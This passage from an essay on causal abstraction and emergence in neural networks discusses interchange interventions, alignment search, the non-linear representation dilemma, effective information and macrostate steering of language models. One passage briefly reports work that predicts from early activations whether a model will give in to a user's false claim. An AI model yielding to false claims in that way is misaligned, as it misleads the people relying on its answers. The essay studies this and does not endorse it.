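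The size of the advantage depends on how often the experimenter sets each state. If the experimenter sets (1, 0) half the time, (0, 0) 49 per cent of the time and (0, 1) only 1 per cent of the time, the necessity of (1, 0) rises from 0.5 to 0.98, and B1 has only a small advantage.

Using the frequencies that occur in practice wouldn't give a neutral number either. Suppose the people using the network only ever enter first pairs that match. B1 then never varies and carries no information, but an experimenter who set it to 0 would still change the answer. Hoel is right that we shouldn't measure causal strength by the inputs a system happens to receive. But the even test is also a choice, and the weights don't determine it. The weights fix how the answer depends on B1, but the number of bits also depends on the test. A higher EI for B1 would therefore give Kim no reason to think that B1 does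 something its realiser doesn't.

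## How many algorithms fit one network?

Passing the test for causal abstraction is evidence about B1 only if most algorithms would fail it. If a researcher could match almost any algorithm to almost any network, "the first pair is equal" would be one of countless variables that could equally be called causes of the answer. Philosophers raised this worry about rocks and walls before anyone raised it about neural networks.

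### Rocks and walls

Putnam's argument that almost any physical system runs almost any program concerns simple programs, such as one that takes no input and alternates between two states, A, B, A, B. A slowly cooling rock is in a different physical state at each of four successive moments. If we label its first and third states "A" and its second and fourth "B", the rock has gone through the program's steps. Other labels would make it run any other program without inputs. John Searle similarly claimed that the molecules in the wall behind him move in so many ways that some pattern among them should match the steps of a word processor. He concluded that computation depends on an observer, as Lerchner now argues about symbols.

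Chalmers replied that a program also determines what would happen from states it never enters on a particular run. The labels on the rock cover only its actual history, so they leave out what it would have done next if it had started in state B. He also required the program's parts to match parts of the rock, so one label can't stand for the whole rock.

Causal abstraction includes both requirements. Many of the 256 experiments on our network set B2 to a value that its inputs would not have produced, and B1 and B2 have separate units. But Chalmers's reply leaves open how we may divide a system into parts, and a translation changes the parts by re-describing the same activations in new coordinates.

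### An idle variable that passes the test

Geiger and colleagues' *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* describes a system that solves the two-pairs task differently from our network. It has two internal variables, D1 and D2. D1 is 1 if the first pair is equal. D2 is 1 if both pairs show the same relation, and the system computes it from all four inputs in one step. The answer is a copy of D2. Nothing uses D1, so overwriting it never changes the answer.

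We now re-describe the system by renaming D1 as B1 and replacing D2 with a variable B2 that is 1 when D1 and D2 agree.

| D1 | D2 | B1 | B2 | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | no |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | yes |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | no |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | yes |

The re-description is one-to-one, so it counts as a translation. B2 is 1 exactly when the two members of the second pair are equal, and the answer is "yes" exactly when B1 and B2 agree. Our own network runs this algorithm.

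The interventions match too. On the input (1, 0, 0, 0), D1 and D2 are both 0, and the answer is "no". Setting only D1 to 1 leaves the answer at "no". But setting B1 to 1 while B2 stays at 1 means setting both D1 and D2 to 1, and the answer becomes "yes", as it does in the algorithm.

B1 and D1 always have the same value, yet B1 is a cause and D1 is idle, because we hold different variables fixed when we change them. Changing D1 while holding D2 fixed has no effect. Changing B1 while holding B2 fixed requires changing D2 as well, and D2 produces the effect.

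### What an unrestricted map can do

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove a much more general result. They allow any one-to-one re-description of each layer's activations, however complicated, and test the match with interchange interventions. Their theorem needs five assumptions:

1. The possible inputs are countable, meaning that we could put them in a numbered list. This holds for texts and for digital images.
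2. Different inputs always produce different activations in every layer, so the network never loses information about its input.
3. In every layer, some activations lead to each possible answer, without a tie.
4. The network is large enough to give each of the algorithm's variables its own unit, in the right order, with at least one unit to spare in each layer.
5. The network solves the task.

Under these assumptions, every algorithm that solves the task is an abstraction of the network.

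The proof builds a map for one layer at a time. The inputs are countable, so the activations that ordinary runs and earlier swaps produce are countable too, whereas a single coordinate can take uncountably many values. We can therefore choose new coordinates so that each one alone identifies the layer's whole pattern of activations. The coordinate we assign to B1 is then enough to work out B1, and the same holds for any variable in any other algorithm.

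Next, suppose an experimenter replaces B1's coordinate with its value from a different input. The coordinates now form a combination that no ordinary run produces, so we can still choose where the map sends it. We choose a pattern of activations that leads to the answer the algorithm requires. Many such patterns are available by the third assumption, because small changes to a pattern don't change the answer it gives. The swap then always has the predicted effect, because we used the algorithm to decide where the map sends the new combination.

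The theorem doesn't apply to our small network because the first hidden layer has the same activations, (0, 0), for the input pairs (0, 0) and (1, 1), which breaks the second assumption. Suppose a rival algorithm copies x1 into a variable V and then computes the answer from V and the other three inputs. On the input (0, 0, 0, 0), changing V from 0 to 1 should change the answer from "yes" to "no". To set V to 1, we could take activations from the input (1, 1, 0, 0), but these are the same as the activations already there, so the answer stays "yes". Because the layer discards the difference between (0, 0) and (1, 1), no map of it, however complicated, could make the rival algorithm fit.

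Large language models may have less of this protection. Sutter and colleagues prove that, if we ignore rounding, a transformer (the kind of network behind these models) almost certainly preserves all differences between inputs while its weights are still random.

### Maps that learn the task

A map may exist but be impossible to find, so Sutter and colleagues also tried to find maps by training them. Their linear maps only rotate or reflect a layer's activations. Their non-linear maps are small neural networks that can be run backwards. They measured success by interchange intervention accuracy, the share of swaps after which the network gives the algorithm's answer.

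One task was the two-pairs task, in which each item is a list of four numbers. In the other, a language model has to continue a sentence such as "Anna and Tom went shopping, and Tom gave a bag to" with "Anna". The algorithm for this task uses one variable to record whether the giver was named first or second, then outputs the other name. The language models were Pythia models with between 31 million and 410 million parameters (adjustable numbers such as weights).

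| Network | Can it do the task? | Map | Accuracy on swaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained, two pairs | yes, over 99% | linear | much lower in the third layer than earlier |
| Trained, two pairs | yes, over 99% | non-linear | near-perfect in every layer |
| Untrained, two pairs | no | most complex non-linear | over 80% |
| Untrained Pythia, every size | no | non-linear | 100% |

The last two rows go beyond the theorem, which assumes that the network solves the task. Strictly, the algorithm is not an abstraction of an untrained network, because the two disagree even without interventions. But researchers often rely on the accuracy score, and a perfect score here is no evidence of how the network works. The random weights scramble the input without destroying it, so the map can learn to work out the right answer and write in activations that produce it. Probes have the same problem, because a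 sufficiently complex probe can learn a task that the network never learned.

Sutter and colleagues did not always find a map that worked. For an algorithm that copies the first item, accuracy stayed near 50 per cent with every kind of map, although the activations seemed to contain the item's identity. They suspect that their non-linear map was too small. The theorem guarantees that a map exists, but not that anyone can learn it from a limited number of examples.

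### Counting explanations

Several algorithms can also fit a network without a complicated map. Our network's first hidden layer fits the algorithm with B1 and B2, and also one whose variables record which item in each pair was larger. The whole second hidden layer fits an algorithm with a single variable for "exactly one pair is unequal". These descriptions don't conflict, since each only leaves out details that another includes. A problem arises when two descriptions that fit equally well contradict each other.

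Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, looked for such conflicts in networks small enough to search thoroughly. One had two inputs, two hidden layers of three units and one output, and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one input is 1. They searched in two ways:

- In the circuit-first search, they deleted parts of the network and kept every remaining part (a circuit) that still computed XOR alone. They then looked for ways to read each unit as a logic gate. They found 85 circuits, with an average of 535.8 readings each, or about 45,500 explanations.
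- In the algorithm-first search, they took two formulas for XOR and looked for units that matched each formula's variables perfectly under interchange interventions. They found 159 ways to do this, with some for each formula.

The median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 in the circuit-first search and from 8 to 3,700 in the algorithm-first search as the hidden layers grew from two units to five. Fewer than 2 per cent of the trained networks had exactly one algorithm-first match, and none had exactly one circuit-first explanation. The number of explanations fell as networks had to compute more functions at once, up to about four. In a larger network trained to tell handwritten 0s from 1s, a search of the last few layers alone found 3,209 valid circuits.

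The explanations disagree less than these counts suggest. For another XOR network, Méloux and colleagues list every algorithm-first match. Of the 56 formulas they tried, four fit, in twelve ways altogether. Two of these formulas, "A or B, and not both" and "not (both or neither)", fit the same units and differ only in which value of each unit we call 1. All twelve matches use the same unit in the first hidden layer to separate "both inputs are 1" from everything else.

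The same network had 114,230 circuit-first readings, and Méloux and colleagues list the 24 that belong to one circuit. Some of these differ only in what a unit would do given a combination of values that never occurs. For example, one reading labels a unit "P or Q" and another labels it "P", where P means "not both" and Q means "neither". The labels disagree only if P is false and Q is true, which is impossible. Others differ in where they draw the line between 0 and 1 for a unit with three levels of activation.

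These differences are mostly about labels, but some are real conflicts. Two circuits with different units can each compute XOR alone, yet they lead to different conclusions about which units the network needs. A network with spare capacity may contain several routes, each sufficient to produce the same answer. Deleting everything outside one circuit can't show which route produced the answer in the intact network.

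### Two inputs that are always equal

An algorithm can also fit a network but pick out the wrong cause. Suppose a network has two inputs, X1 and X2. It copies X1 into a hidden unit and then to the output, and X2 has no effect on the output. Suppose also that the inputs are always equal, so the only cases are (0, 0) and (1, 1).

Suppose an algorithm has an input Y1, a middle variable Y2 that copies Y1, and an output Y3 that copies Y2. We match Y2 to the hidden unit and Y3 to the network's output, but match Y1 to X2. The algorithm gives the correct values on both inputs, and when we set the hidden unit to 0 or 1, the output changes as the algorithm predicts. The match passes every test, so a researcher would report that X2 caused the output. But on the input (1, 0), the algorithm predicts 0 and the network outputs 1, which shows that the match is wrong.

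Our network has a version of this problem. If the second pair is always a copy of the first, we can match B1 to h3 and h4 and B2 to h1 and h2. Every swap still gives the right answer, although the units we labelled "the first pair is equal" respond only to the second pair. The input (1, 0, 0, 0) shows the error because only its second pair is equal.

The algorithm would still misdescribe how the network produces its output if researchers restricted it to cases where the two inputs are equal, even though its predictions for those cases would be accurate. On an interventionist view, this is because an experimenter can set X1 and X2 independently, and changing X2 alone has no effect. The test did not reveal this because it never included such a change.

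### Four ways to restrict the match

Researchers have suggested several restrictions that might rule out bad matches. The first allows only linear maps, and it does rule out the re-description of D1 and D2. Suppose the answer is "yes" when a weighted sum of a layer's activations exceeds some threshold. If a linear map gives B1 and B2 separate coordinates, and we hold any other coordinates fixed, the sum splits into one part that depends on B1's coordinate and another that depends on B2's. The algorithm requires "yes" when B1 and B2 are both 0 or both 1, and "no" when they differ. But the two "yes" totals add up to the same number as the two "no" totals, because each pair includes both values of each part once. The "yes" totals therefore can't both exceed the threshold while the "no" totals both stay at or below it. This may also be why Sutter and colleagues found that linear maps did so much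 worse in the third layer of their small network, whose activations determine the answer through a weighted sum.

The restriction to linear matches also fits how networks compute, since each unit takes a weighted sum of the previous layer and can read a linear coordinate directly. Whether a linear match exists is a fact about the network. But a rule that only linear matches count could miss real variables. Geiger and colleagues cite small networks, trained to repeat sequences, that store a symbol's position in the size of a vector and its identity in the vector's direction. They know of no pretrained large language model that represents a causal variable non-linearly, so the rule may work as an assumption for such models. The rule still doesn't guarantee a single explanation, since Méloux and colleagues found their rival explanations without re-describing the activations.

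A second proposal requires the interventions to be modular, meaning that they combine as ordinary interventions do. Whether they are modular doesn't depend on the investigator. However, this requirement excludes very little here, because every translation gives a modular set of interventions, including the one that turns the idle D1 into B1 and the ones in the theorem of Sutter and colleagues.

Testing the match on new inputs is a better filter, and trying (1, 0) solves the puzzle about X1 and X2. Sutter and colleagues' maps worked on test examples held out from training, but accuracy was low when the test sentences used entirely new names. So ordinary held-out examples may not be enough, and researchers may need new kinds of input. For instance, if a child solves the two-pairs task with shapes and faces by comparing each pair separately, we would expect the same method to work with arrows,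 provided the child can tell up from down. If the child fails, we should doubt that any state in the child's mind represents sameness in general.

Once the investigator has chosen new inputs, the network determines whether the algorithm still matches it on them. Testing a finite set of inputs can't establish whether the match holds on all the others, because for any network we could build a second one that behaves identically on every tested input and differently on the next. Which inputs matter also depends on what the investigator wants to explain.

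The last restriction is simplicity, which can apply to the algorithm or to the map. Méloux and colleagues found that simplicity did not single out one explanation, and they ask whether we should reject a quite different explanation just because it uses one more node. Simplicity also depends on which variables we start from. We can get B2 by checking whether D1 and D2 agree, and D2 by checking whether B1 and B2 agree, so neither pair is simpler in itself. We need a reason to start from one pair, such as the system storing D2 as a separate value but not B2.

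The simplicity of the map is more informative. Sutter and colleagues followed the 410-million-parameter Pythia model through training. It began to learn the names task at around step 3,000, but an eight-layer non-linear map scored almost perfectly throughout, even before training. One- and two-layer maps reached perfect scores only later, and linear maps came close only once training had finished. So the map needed for a good match became simpler as the model learned the task. This change can be measured relative to a chosen family of maps, but Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to decide how much complexity is too much.

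### Discovered or stipulated

Geiger and colleagues respond by separating implementation from explanation. They are inclined to accept that a network implements every algorithm that some translation matches to it, because each match allows perfect control of the network in principle, and the proof gives a method for that control. But they don't think every implementation explains much, since we usually want to predict what a system will do in new situations or after more training. They think the translations we should allow depend partly on the system and partly on those aims.

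This is a reasonable way to use the word "implement", but it weakens the case for higher-level causes. If every algorithm that a map can match counts equally, then the idle D1 gains a causal role just by being redescribed, with no change to the system. Someone who accepts Kim's argument could say the same of every higher-level variable. Lerchner's claim that computation depends on a describer also looks stronger if the describer may choose any map.

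The objection is much weaker against B1 in our small network. We match B1 to two of the network's own units, with no change of coordinates. Overwriting them changes the answer without changing any other unit in that layer, whereas overwriting D1 alone in the idle system does nothing. This difference between the two systems is a fact we discover by experiment.

We choose the range of inputs and the kinds of map that count, but after that, whether an algorithm fits is not up to us. A researcher who claims that an abstract variable causes a network's answer should therefore state both choices. A claim that holds for rotations of one layer and for familiar names may fail for new names, and if any map is allowed, the claim may be true of every network that solves the task.

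## What experiments on trained networks show

The small network has two units set aside for B1 because people chose its weights. A trained network that does the same task might spread B1 over many units, or use a method that never compares the first pair. To find out, some researchers overwrite activations and check whether the answer changes as it would under a proposed algorithm. Others calculate measures of emergence, some of which involve no intervention.

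### Finding B1 and B2 after training

Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, trained networks with three hidden layers on the two-pairs task. Each object was a list of random numbers. After 1.92 million examples, the networks got every answer right, including on objects that had not appeared in training.

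A search for one group of units that holds B1 and another that holds B2 can fail even if the network uses both variables. In the earlier example, two hidden units hold the point (s, t) rotated by 20 degrees. Suppose the network answers "yes" when the units add up to more than 1.8, which happens only if s and t are both 1. On the input (1, 0), the units hold 0.94 and −0.34. If we treat the second unit as t and set it to 0.60, its value on the input (1, 1), the sum is 1.54 and the answer is still "no". An algorithm that stores t and then checks whether both values are 1 would answer "yes" after t was changed to 1. But if we rotate the activations back, replace only the coordinate for t, and rotate them forward again, the units hold 1.28 and 0.60, which add up to 1.88, so the answer is "yes".

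Distributed alignment search, introduced by Geiger and colleagues, looks for such a rotation automatically. It assigns some of the rotated coordinates to B1 and others to B2, performs swaps, and adjusts the rotation so that the network's answers agree with the algorithm's more often, while the network's weights stay fixed. The table gives the share of swaps after which the network and the algorithm agreed, taking the best of three runs for each rotation. Both answers were equally common, so guessing would score about 0.5.

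| How B1 and B2 match the layer | First hidden layer | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Windows of neighbouring units | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.52 |
| The unit-by-unit match closest to the learned rotation | 0.73 | 0.56 | 0.48 |
| Rotation of 16 units, 1 coordinate per variable | 0.88 | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| Rotation of 16 units, 2 per variable | 0.97 | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Rotation of 16 units, 8 per variable | 1.00 | 0.57 | 0.50 |
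| Rotation of 32 units, 16 per variable | 0.99 | 0.67 | 0.53 |

The algorithm fits the first hidden layer almost perfectly after the right rotation, and no grouping of units that the researchers tried came close. But they tried only windows of neighbouring units, although the order of units in a layer is arbitrary and there are about 600 million ways to choose 16 units out of 32. The paper also reports the same nine search scores for this task and for a quite different one, so one of the two rows is probably a copying mistake. The 0.73 is a better guide to how well single units can do.

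The scores come from the same kind of examples that the search used to find the rotation. This is probably harmless, because a rotation of 16 coordinates has only 120 adjustable angles, and fitting them to 640,000 examples leaves little room for memorisation.

With eight coordinates per variable, B1 and B2 fill the whole 16-unit layer, and each swap of B1 replaces half of it. The row with two coordinates per variable is more informative, because twelve coordinates stay unchanged and the swaps still give the predicted answer 97 per cent of the time. The match fails in the later layers, presumably because the network has already begun to combine the two comparisons. The earlier argument about linear maps and weighted sums predicts this failure for the third layer.

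Geiger and colleagues also tried two other algorithms that solve the task. One stores only B1 and computes everything else in the last step. It scored between 0.85 and 0.99 in the first layer, as expected, since it is the same algorithm with B2 left out. The other stores the identity of the first object. It scored no higher than 0.55 in any layer, so with linear maps the test can reject an algorithm that gives all the right answers.

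As a further check, they ran the search on networks with random weights, which do the task no better than chance. In small networks no rotation helped, but accuracy rose once the hidden layer was orders of magnitude wider than the input. They take this to confirm that the method can't create new behaviour from random structure. The results for very wide networks seem to be evidence against that, and look like a milder form of the problem with non-linear maps. This concern hardly applies to the scores in the table, because those trained networks had hidden layers only as wide as their input.

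In these trained networks, B1 ("the first pair is equal") has no units of its own. Someone who counts single activations as causes, but not directions, therefore has to say that nothing in the first hidden layer corresponds to B1, even though an experimenter can control the answer by changing B1 there. Kim's position is less awkward, because he can still say that the pattern across all the units is the cause.

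### A stored relation, or two stored words

In their other experiment, Geiger and colleagues further trained BERT, an older language model, to judge whether one sentence follows from another that differs by a single word. For example, "a man is talking to someone in a taxi" implies "a man is talking to someone in a car." Negation reverses the direction of the inference, so "people are not playing sitars" doesn't imply "people are not playing instruments."

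The proposed algorithm has one variable for whether the first word entails the second and another for whether the sentences contain a negation. In the ninth of BERT's twelve layers, a rotation that gave each variable 256 of the 768 coordinates scored 1.00, while the closest match to single units scored 0.51.

Geiger and colleagues then searched the coordinates that appeared to hold the relation for a smaller set that controlled only the identity of one of the words, and found one that scored 0.98. The coordinates actually stored the two words, from which later layers could work out the relation. When they searched B1 in the equality network for a part that controlled only the identity of the first object, the score was 0.51. That network seems to have kept the result of the comparison but not the identities of the objects.

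In the small network, a match can be perfect before the network has compared the two items. Suppose we add a layer in front of the first hidden layer, with four units that copy the four inputs. We match B1 to the first two copies and count (0, 0) and (1, 1) as "equal". Every swap of both copies then gives the answer that the algorithm predicts. We can tell that the network has not yet compared the items because swapping only the copy of x1 has the same effect as changing x1 alone. No such swap exists in h1 and h2, where the inputs (0, 0) and (1, 1) produce the same pattern.

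By Woodward's criterion, the relation between the words is a cause of BERT's answer, because changing the relation changes the answer. A researcher who reported that BERT had computed the relation by the ninth layer would probably be right that the answer depends on it, but wrong about when the computation happened.

### Same value, different realiser

An interchange intervention tests Woodward's conditional irrelevance whenever the input supplying the new activations gives B1 the value it already had, but through different objects, because the swap then changes only the realiser of that value.

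Interchange intervention accuracy counts such swaps together with the ones that change B1. Méloux and colleagues explain that a perfect score for every variable means all possible interventions have the same effect at both levels, so a perfect score covers conditional irrelevance too. A lower score doesn't show where the failures are. To see what gets lost, we can make a bad match in the small network by assigning B1 to h1 alone. There are sixteen ways to combine an original first pair with a replacement.

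| Swaps of h1 alone | Number | Agree with the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the value of B1 | 8 | 7 |
| Change the value of B1 | 8 | 4 |
| All | 16 | 11 |

The overall accuracy is 69 per cent. Among the swaps that keep the value, only the one that replaces (1, 0) with a value from (0, 1) fails. Both pairs are unequal, so the answer should stay the same. But the swap sets h1 to 0 while h2 is already 0, and the network then computes as if the pair were equal. Conditional irrelevance fails in this case, which can't be seen from the overall accuracy alone.

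Swaps that keep the value aren't enough on their own either. A unit that does nothing would pass all of them, because overwriting it would never change the answer. A good match has to pass both halves of the test, and researchers could easily report them separately.

Geiger and colleagues report only the overall accuracy for the equality network. An accuracy of 1.00 leaves almost no room for failures in either kind of swap, as long as both kinds were common in the sample. At 0.88, if half the swaps kept the value and all the errors fell among them, 24 per cent of those swaps would have changed the answer when they shouldn't have. So the perfect match is good evidence that the realiser made no difference to the answer, but accuracy ignores smaller changes in the probabilities that the network gives to "yes" and "no".

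Conditional irrelevance can be tested more directly when a rotation leaves some coordinates unassigned to any variable. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes distributed alignment search as dividing the activations into one part for each variable and an extra part for activity that makes no difference to behaviour. In our small network, the difference d = h1 − h2 is such an extra part. Changing d from 1 to −1 while a stays at 1 replaces (1, 0) with (0, 1), which should not matter if conditional irrelevance holds. The standard swaps never make this change, because they keep the extra part from the original input. An experimenter could copy the extra part from another input, leave B1 and B2 alone, and check that the answer stays the same.

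### Steering a language model between phases

Researchers seldom have an algorithm to test in a large language model, so they can also use a program to search for the higher-level variables. Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026) do this in *Understanding, Predicting, and Steering LLM Behavior via Representational Effective Theory*, by analogy with physics, where temperature and pressure describe a gas without listing its molecules.

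They run a language model and record the activations of one middle layer for every token (a word or piece of a word) so far. A small network, the encoder, compresses this record into 128 numbers, which they call the macrostate. A second small network predicts the next macrostate from the current one, and they train both networks to make this prediction accurate. They train the predictor to match the output of a slowly updated copy of the encoder, to avoid a macrostate that never changes, which would be perfectly predictable but useless.

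The goal is approximate informational closure. When the model's processing is deterministic, the full record determines the next macrostate, so anything the current macrostate fails to predict is information the detail would have added. Ustaomeroglu and Qu therefore score each description by how well it predicts its own next value. Theirs scored higher than the raw activations and several standard summaries of them, for every model and dataset they tried. This is less impressive than it sounds, because theirs was the one they had trained to predict itself. The result also concerns prediction and comes from observing the model run, without intervening on it.

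To see what the macrostates meant, they recorded the open-weight model GPT-OSS-20B as it solved mathematics problems. They sorted the macrostates into 64 clusters, merged the clusters into twelve groups, and had another language model name the groups. The names included setting up the problem, manipulating symbols, checking values and resolving an ambiguity. The sequence of groups described the model's reasoning fairly well. Other language models compared this sequence with a description written from the text itself and rated the similarity at 5.74 out of 10 on average, against 3.52 for features from a sparse autoencoder. A sparse autoencoder is a tool that represents activations using a long list of features, only a few of which are active at once.

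The macrostates also helped predict, from the first 5 to 10 per cent of a model's response, whether it would give in to a user's false claim. Macrostates trained only to predict their own future did better than chance, but worse than those also trained on labelled examples of the behaviour. So the description that best predicts its own future is not necessarily the one that matters for a particular effect, just as the best grouping of the first pair depended on which layers we scored.

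The macrostates could predict the model's behaviour without causing it, as a barometer predicts a storm, so Ustaomeroglu and Qu also intervened. They nudged the activations in the direction that moved the macrostate towards a chosen cluster. When asked to add the numbers from 1 to 11, the model normally added them one at a time. After a short push towards a cluster named "known formula retrieval", it used the formula n(n + 1)/2. It also used the formula when pushed away from the cluster that was active during the step-by-step addition.

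They then took 33 new prompts, some about mathematics and some about creative writing, and steered the model towards a cluster for resolving ambiguities. The expected behaviour appeared in 30. When they steered with sparse autoencoder features instead, after a careful search for the right ones, it appeared in 20.

This is stronger evidence than a correlation that the macrostates can be used to control the text, but it is weaker than the evidence from the swaps in the equality network. A push changes thousands of activations, which the encoder condenses to 128 numbers, so it may also change things that the macrostate leaves out, and those changes could be what alters the text. The idle variable G raised the same problem, because changing it sometimes changed the answer only by changing the variable a as well. One control would be a push of the same size that leaves the macrostate unchanged.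 If the text still changed just as much, the macrostate would not be the cause.

That control is also the test of conditional irrelevance, and the main steering experiments don't include it. The results on the 33 prompts come closest. The prompts start from very different activations, and pushing them all towards one cluster usually produced one kind of behaviour. But a cluster is a region, not a single value, and "resolves an ambiguity" is a broad effect, so the result doesn't show how much the detail inside the cluster matters. None of the interventions on trained networks described so far has a separately reported result for changing the realiser while keeping the higher-level value fixed.

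The steering also had limits. When asked to add the numbers from 1 to 61, the model used the formula however the researchers steered it, even towards step-by-step addition. They conclude that steering can choose among methods that are already plausible for the prompt but can't create new ones. In Woodward's terms, the claim that this macrostate causes step-by-step addition holds in some background circumstances but fails in others, such as when the sum is five times longer.

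### Networks trained on data with a known structure

Nobody knows the right higher-level variables for a real language model in advance, so some researchers generate the training data themselves, for example with a hidden Markov model. This is a process that moves at random between hidden states and emits a visible symbol at each step, with probabilities that depend on the state. Someone who sees only the symbols can still work out how likely each hidden state is, and these probabilities contain everything in the history that helps predict the next symbol.

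Abdullah X (2026) trained tiny transformers on symbols from six families of hidden Markov models, with three runs per family. The networks' predictions were close to the best possible. Their activations contained part of the information about how likely each hidden state was, and clusters of activations recovered some of the coarse pattern of transitions between states. Because the data come from a known process, the benchmark also specifies exactly what the network should output if an experimenter forces it into a given state. This is an advantage over judging whether a steered text "resolves an ambiguity", which can depend on the researcher's expectations.

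Data like these would also suit the missing test. Suppose one symbol appears only when the process is in state 3. Every history that ends in that symbol then calls for the same predictions, whatever the earlier symbols were. The activations after two such histories are two realisers of "the process is in state 3". An experimenter could swap one for the other and check whether the network's predictions stay the same, both immediately and later in the sequence.

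*Transformers Represent Causal Abstractions*, a 2025 workshop paper, uses training data from a hidden Markov model with an adjustable amount of higher-level structure. As the researchers changed that amount, the transformer's internal representations and dynamics changed systematically. They call the evidence preliminary. Because they changed the training data, the experiment is evidence about what causes a network to form abstract representations. To test whether those representations cause the output, they would have to overwrite them.

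Behaviour can also suggest that a network contains an abstract variable. Butkus and Kriegeskorte (2025), in *Causal Discovery and Inference through Next-Token Prediction*, trained a transformer on small causal models whose variables are weighted sums plus noise. It could answer questions about what would have happened otherwise, even for causal models where it had seen only the results of interventions. This is hard to explain unless the network combined what it had learned about each causal model with a general method for answering such questions. But correct answers alone don't show where in the activations that knowledge or that method is represented, so we couldn't say which variable to set.

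### Effective information during training

Marrow, Michaud and Hoel (*Examining the Causal Structures of Deep Neural Networks Using Information Theory*, 2020) applied Hoel's effective information (EI) to trained networks. To calculate the EI between two layers, they divided each unit's range of activations into equal bins. They then set every unit in the earlier layer to an independent random activation, repeated this ten million times, and calculated the mutual information between the two layers' states.

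This takes a lot of computation, so the networks were small. Marrow and colleagues trained three networks on each of two tasks. The networks that sorted irises into three species from four measurements had layers of 4, 5, 5 and 3 units. For recognising handwritten digits, the researchers shrank the images to 5 by 5 pixels, kept only the digits 0 to 4, and used layers of 25, 6, 6 and 5 units.

EI changed most while the networks were learning fastest, then stayed roughly flat during overfitting, when a network keeps improving on its training examples but not on new ones. Marrow and colleagues describe this as a qualitative observation, and three runs per task are too few to support much more. They also added layers that the digit network didn't need, and EI in those layers hardly changed.

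They split EI into sensitivity and degeneracy. Sensitivity is the information that each connection would pass on if it were the only one. Degeneracy is the information lost because connections overlap, and EI is sensitivity minus degeneracy. We can calculate both for the step in our network from h1 and h2 to the unit that holds a, if we allow only the activations 0 and 1.

- Alone, each of h1 and h2 would determine a perfectly and pass on 1 bit, so sensitivity is 2 bits.
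- Together they give a sum of 0 a quarter of the time, 1 half the time and 2 a quarter of the time, so EI is 1.5 bits.
- Degeneracy is the remaining 0.5 bits. It arises because a sum of 1 doesn't reveal whether the pattern was (1, 0) or (0, 1).

Marrow and colleagues found that in many hidden and output layers, sensitivity rose first and degeneracy rose later. This might happen if networks first learned to pass differences on and then learned which ones to ignore. But a rise in degeneracy doesn't show which differences a layer ignores, and it may have other causes, such as connections that interfere with each other without serving a purpose.

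The random settings are also a problem because a quarter of them put (1, 1) into h1 and h2, a pattern that no input produces. With only the three patterns that do occur, EI was 0.92 bits. Marrow and colleagues defend the random settings as a fair sample of how a network would handle unfamiliar data. That is reasonable for an input layer, which might receive any input, but later layers receive only what the layers before them can send.

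The study measured how strongly one layer influences the next and did not look for causal emergence. Its bins merge nearby activations of a single unit, and Marrow and colleagues chose them to get a stable measurement. They never merged patterns across units into a higher-level variable and compared its score with the finer description's. The results therefore neither support nor undermine the idea that B1 could be a stronger cause than its realiser.

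*Finding emergence in data by maximizing effective information* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) presents a method for the missing search. It trains a program on recordings of a system to find the coarser description with the highest EI. The method was tested on simulated data and on brain scans of people watching film clips, and it reduced the scans to a single changing number. Someone could run it on recordings of a network's activations, though the result would still depend on how the test is set up.

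### Sequences and single words

"Information emergence" is a different measure from causal emergence, despite the similar name. *Quantifying Semantic Emergence in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses it to assess how well a language model draws meaning from its input. At each layer, the paper estimates how much a whole sequence of tokens (the macro level) reduces uncertainty and compares this with the estimate for individual tokens (the micro level).

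Both levels here are sizes of input, not abstract variables that supervene on the activations, so the exclusion problem does not arise between them. The comparison is closer to the one Rosas and colleagues make between a whole and its parts. A high score would mean that a layer carries information that depends on how words combine. Like a successful probe, it would not show whether the later layers use that information to produce the next word.
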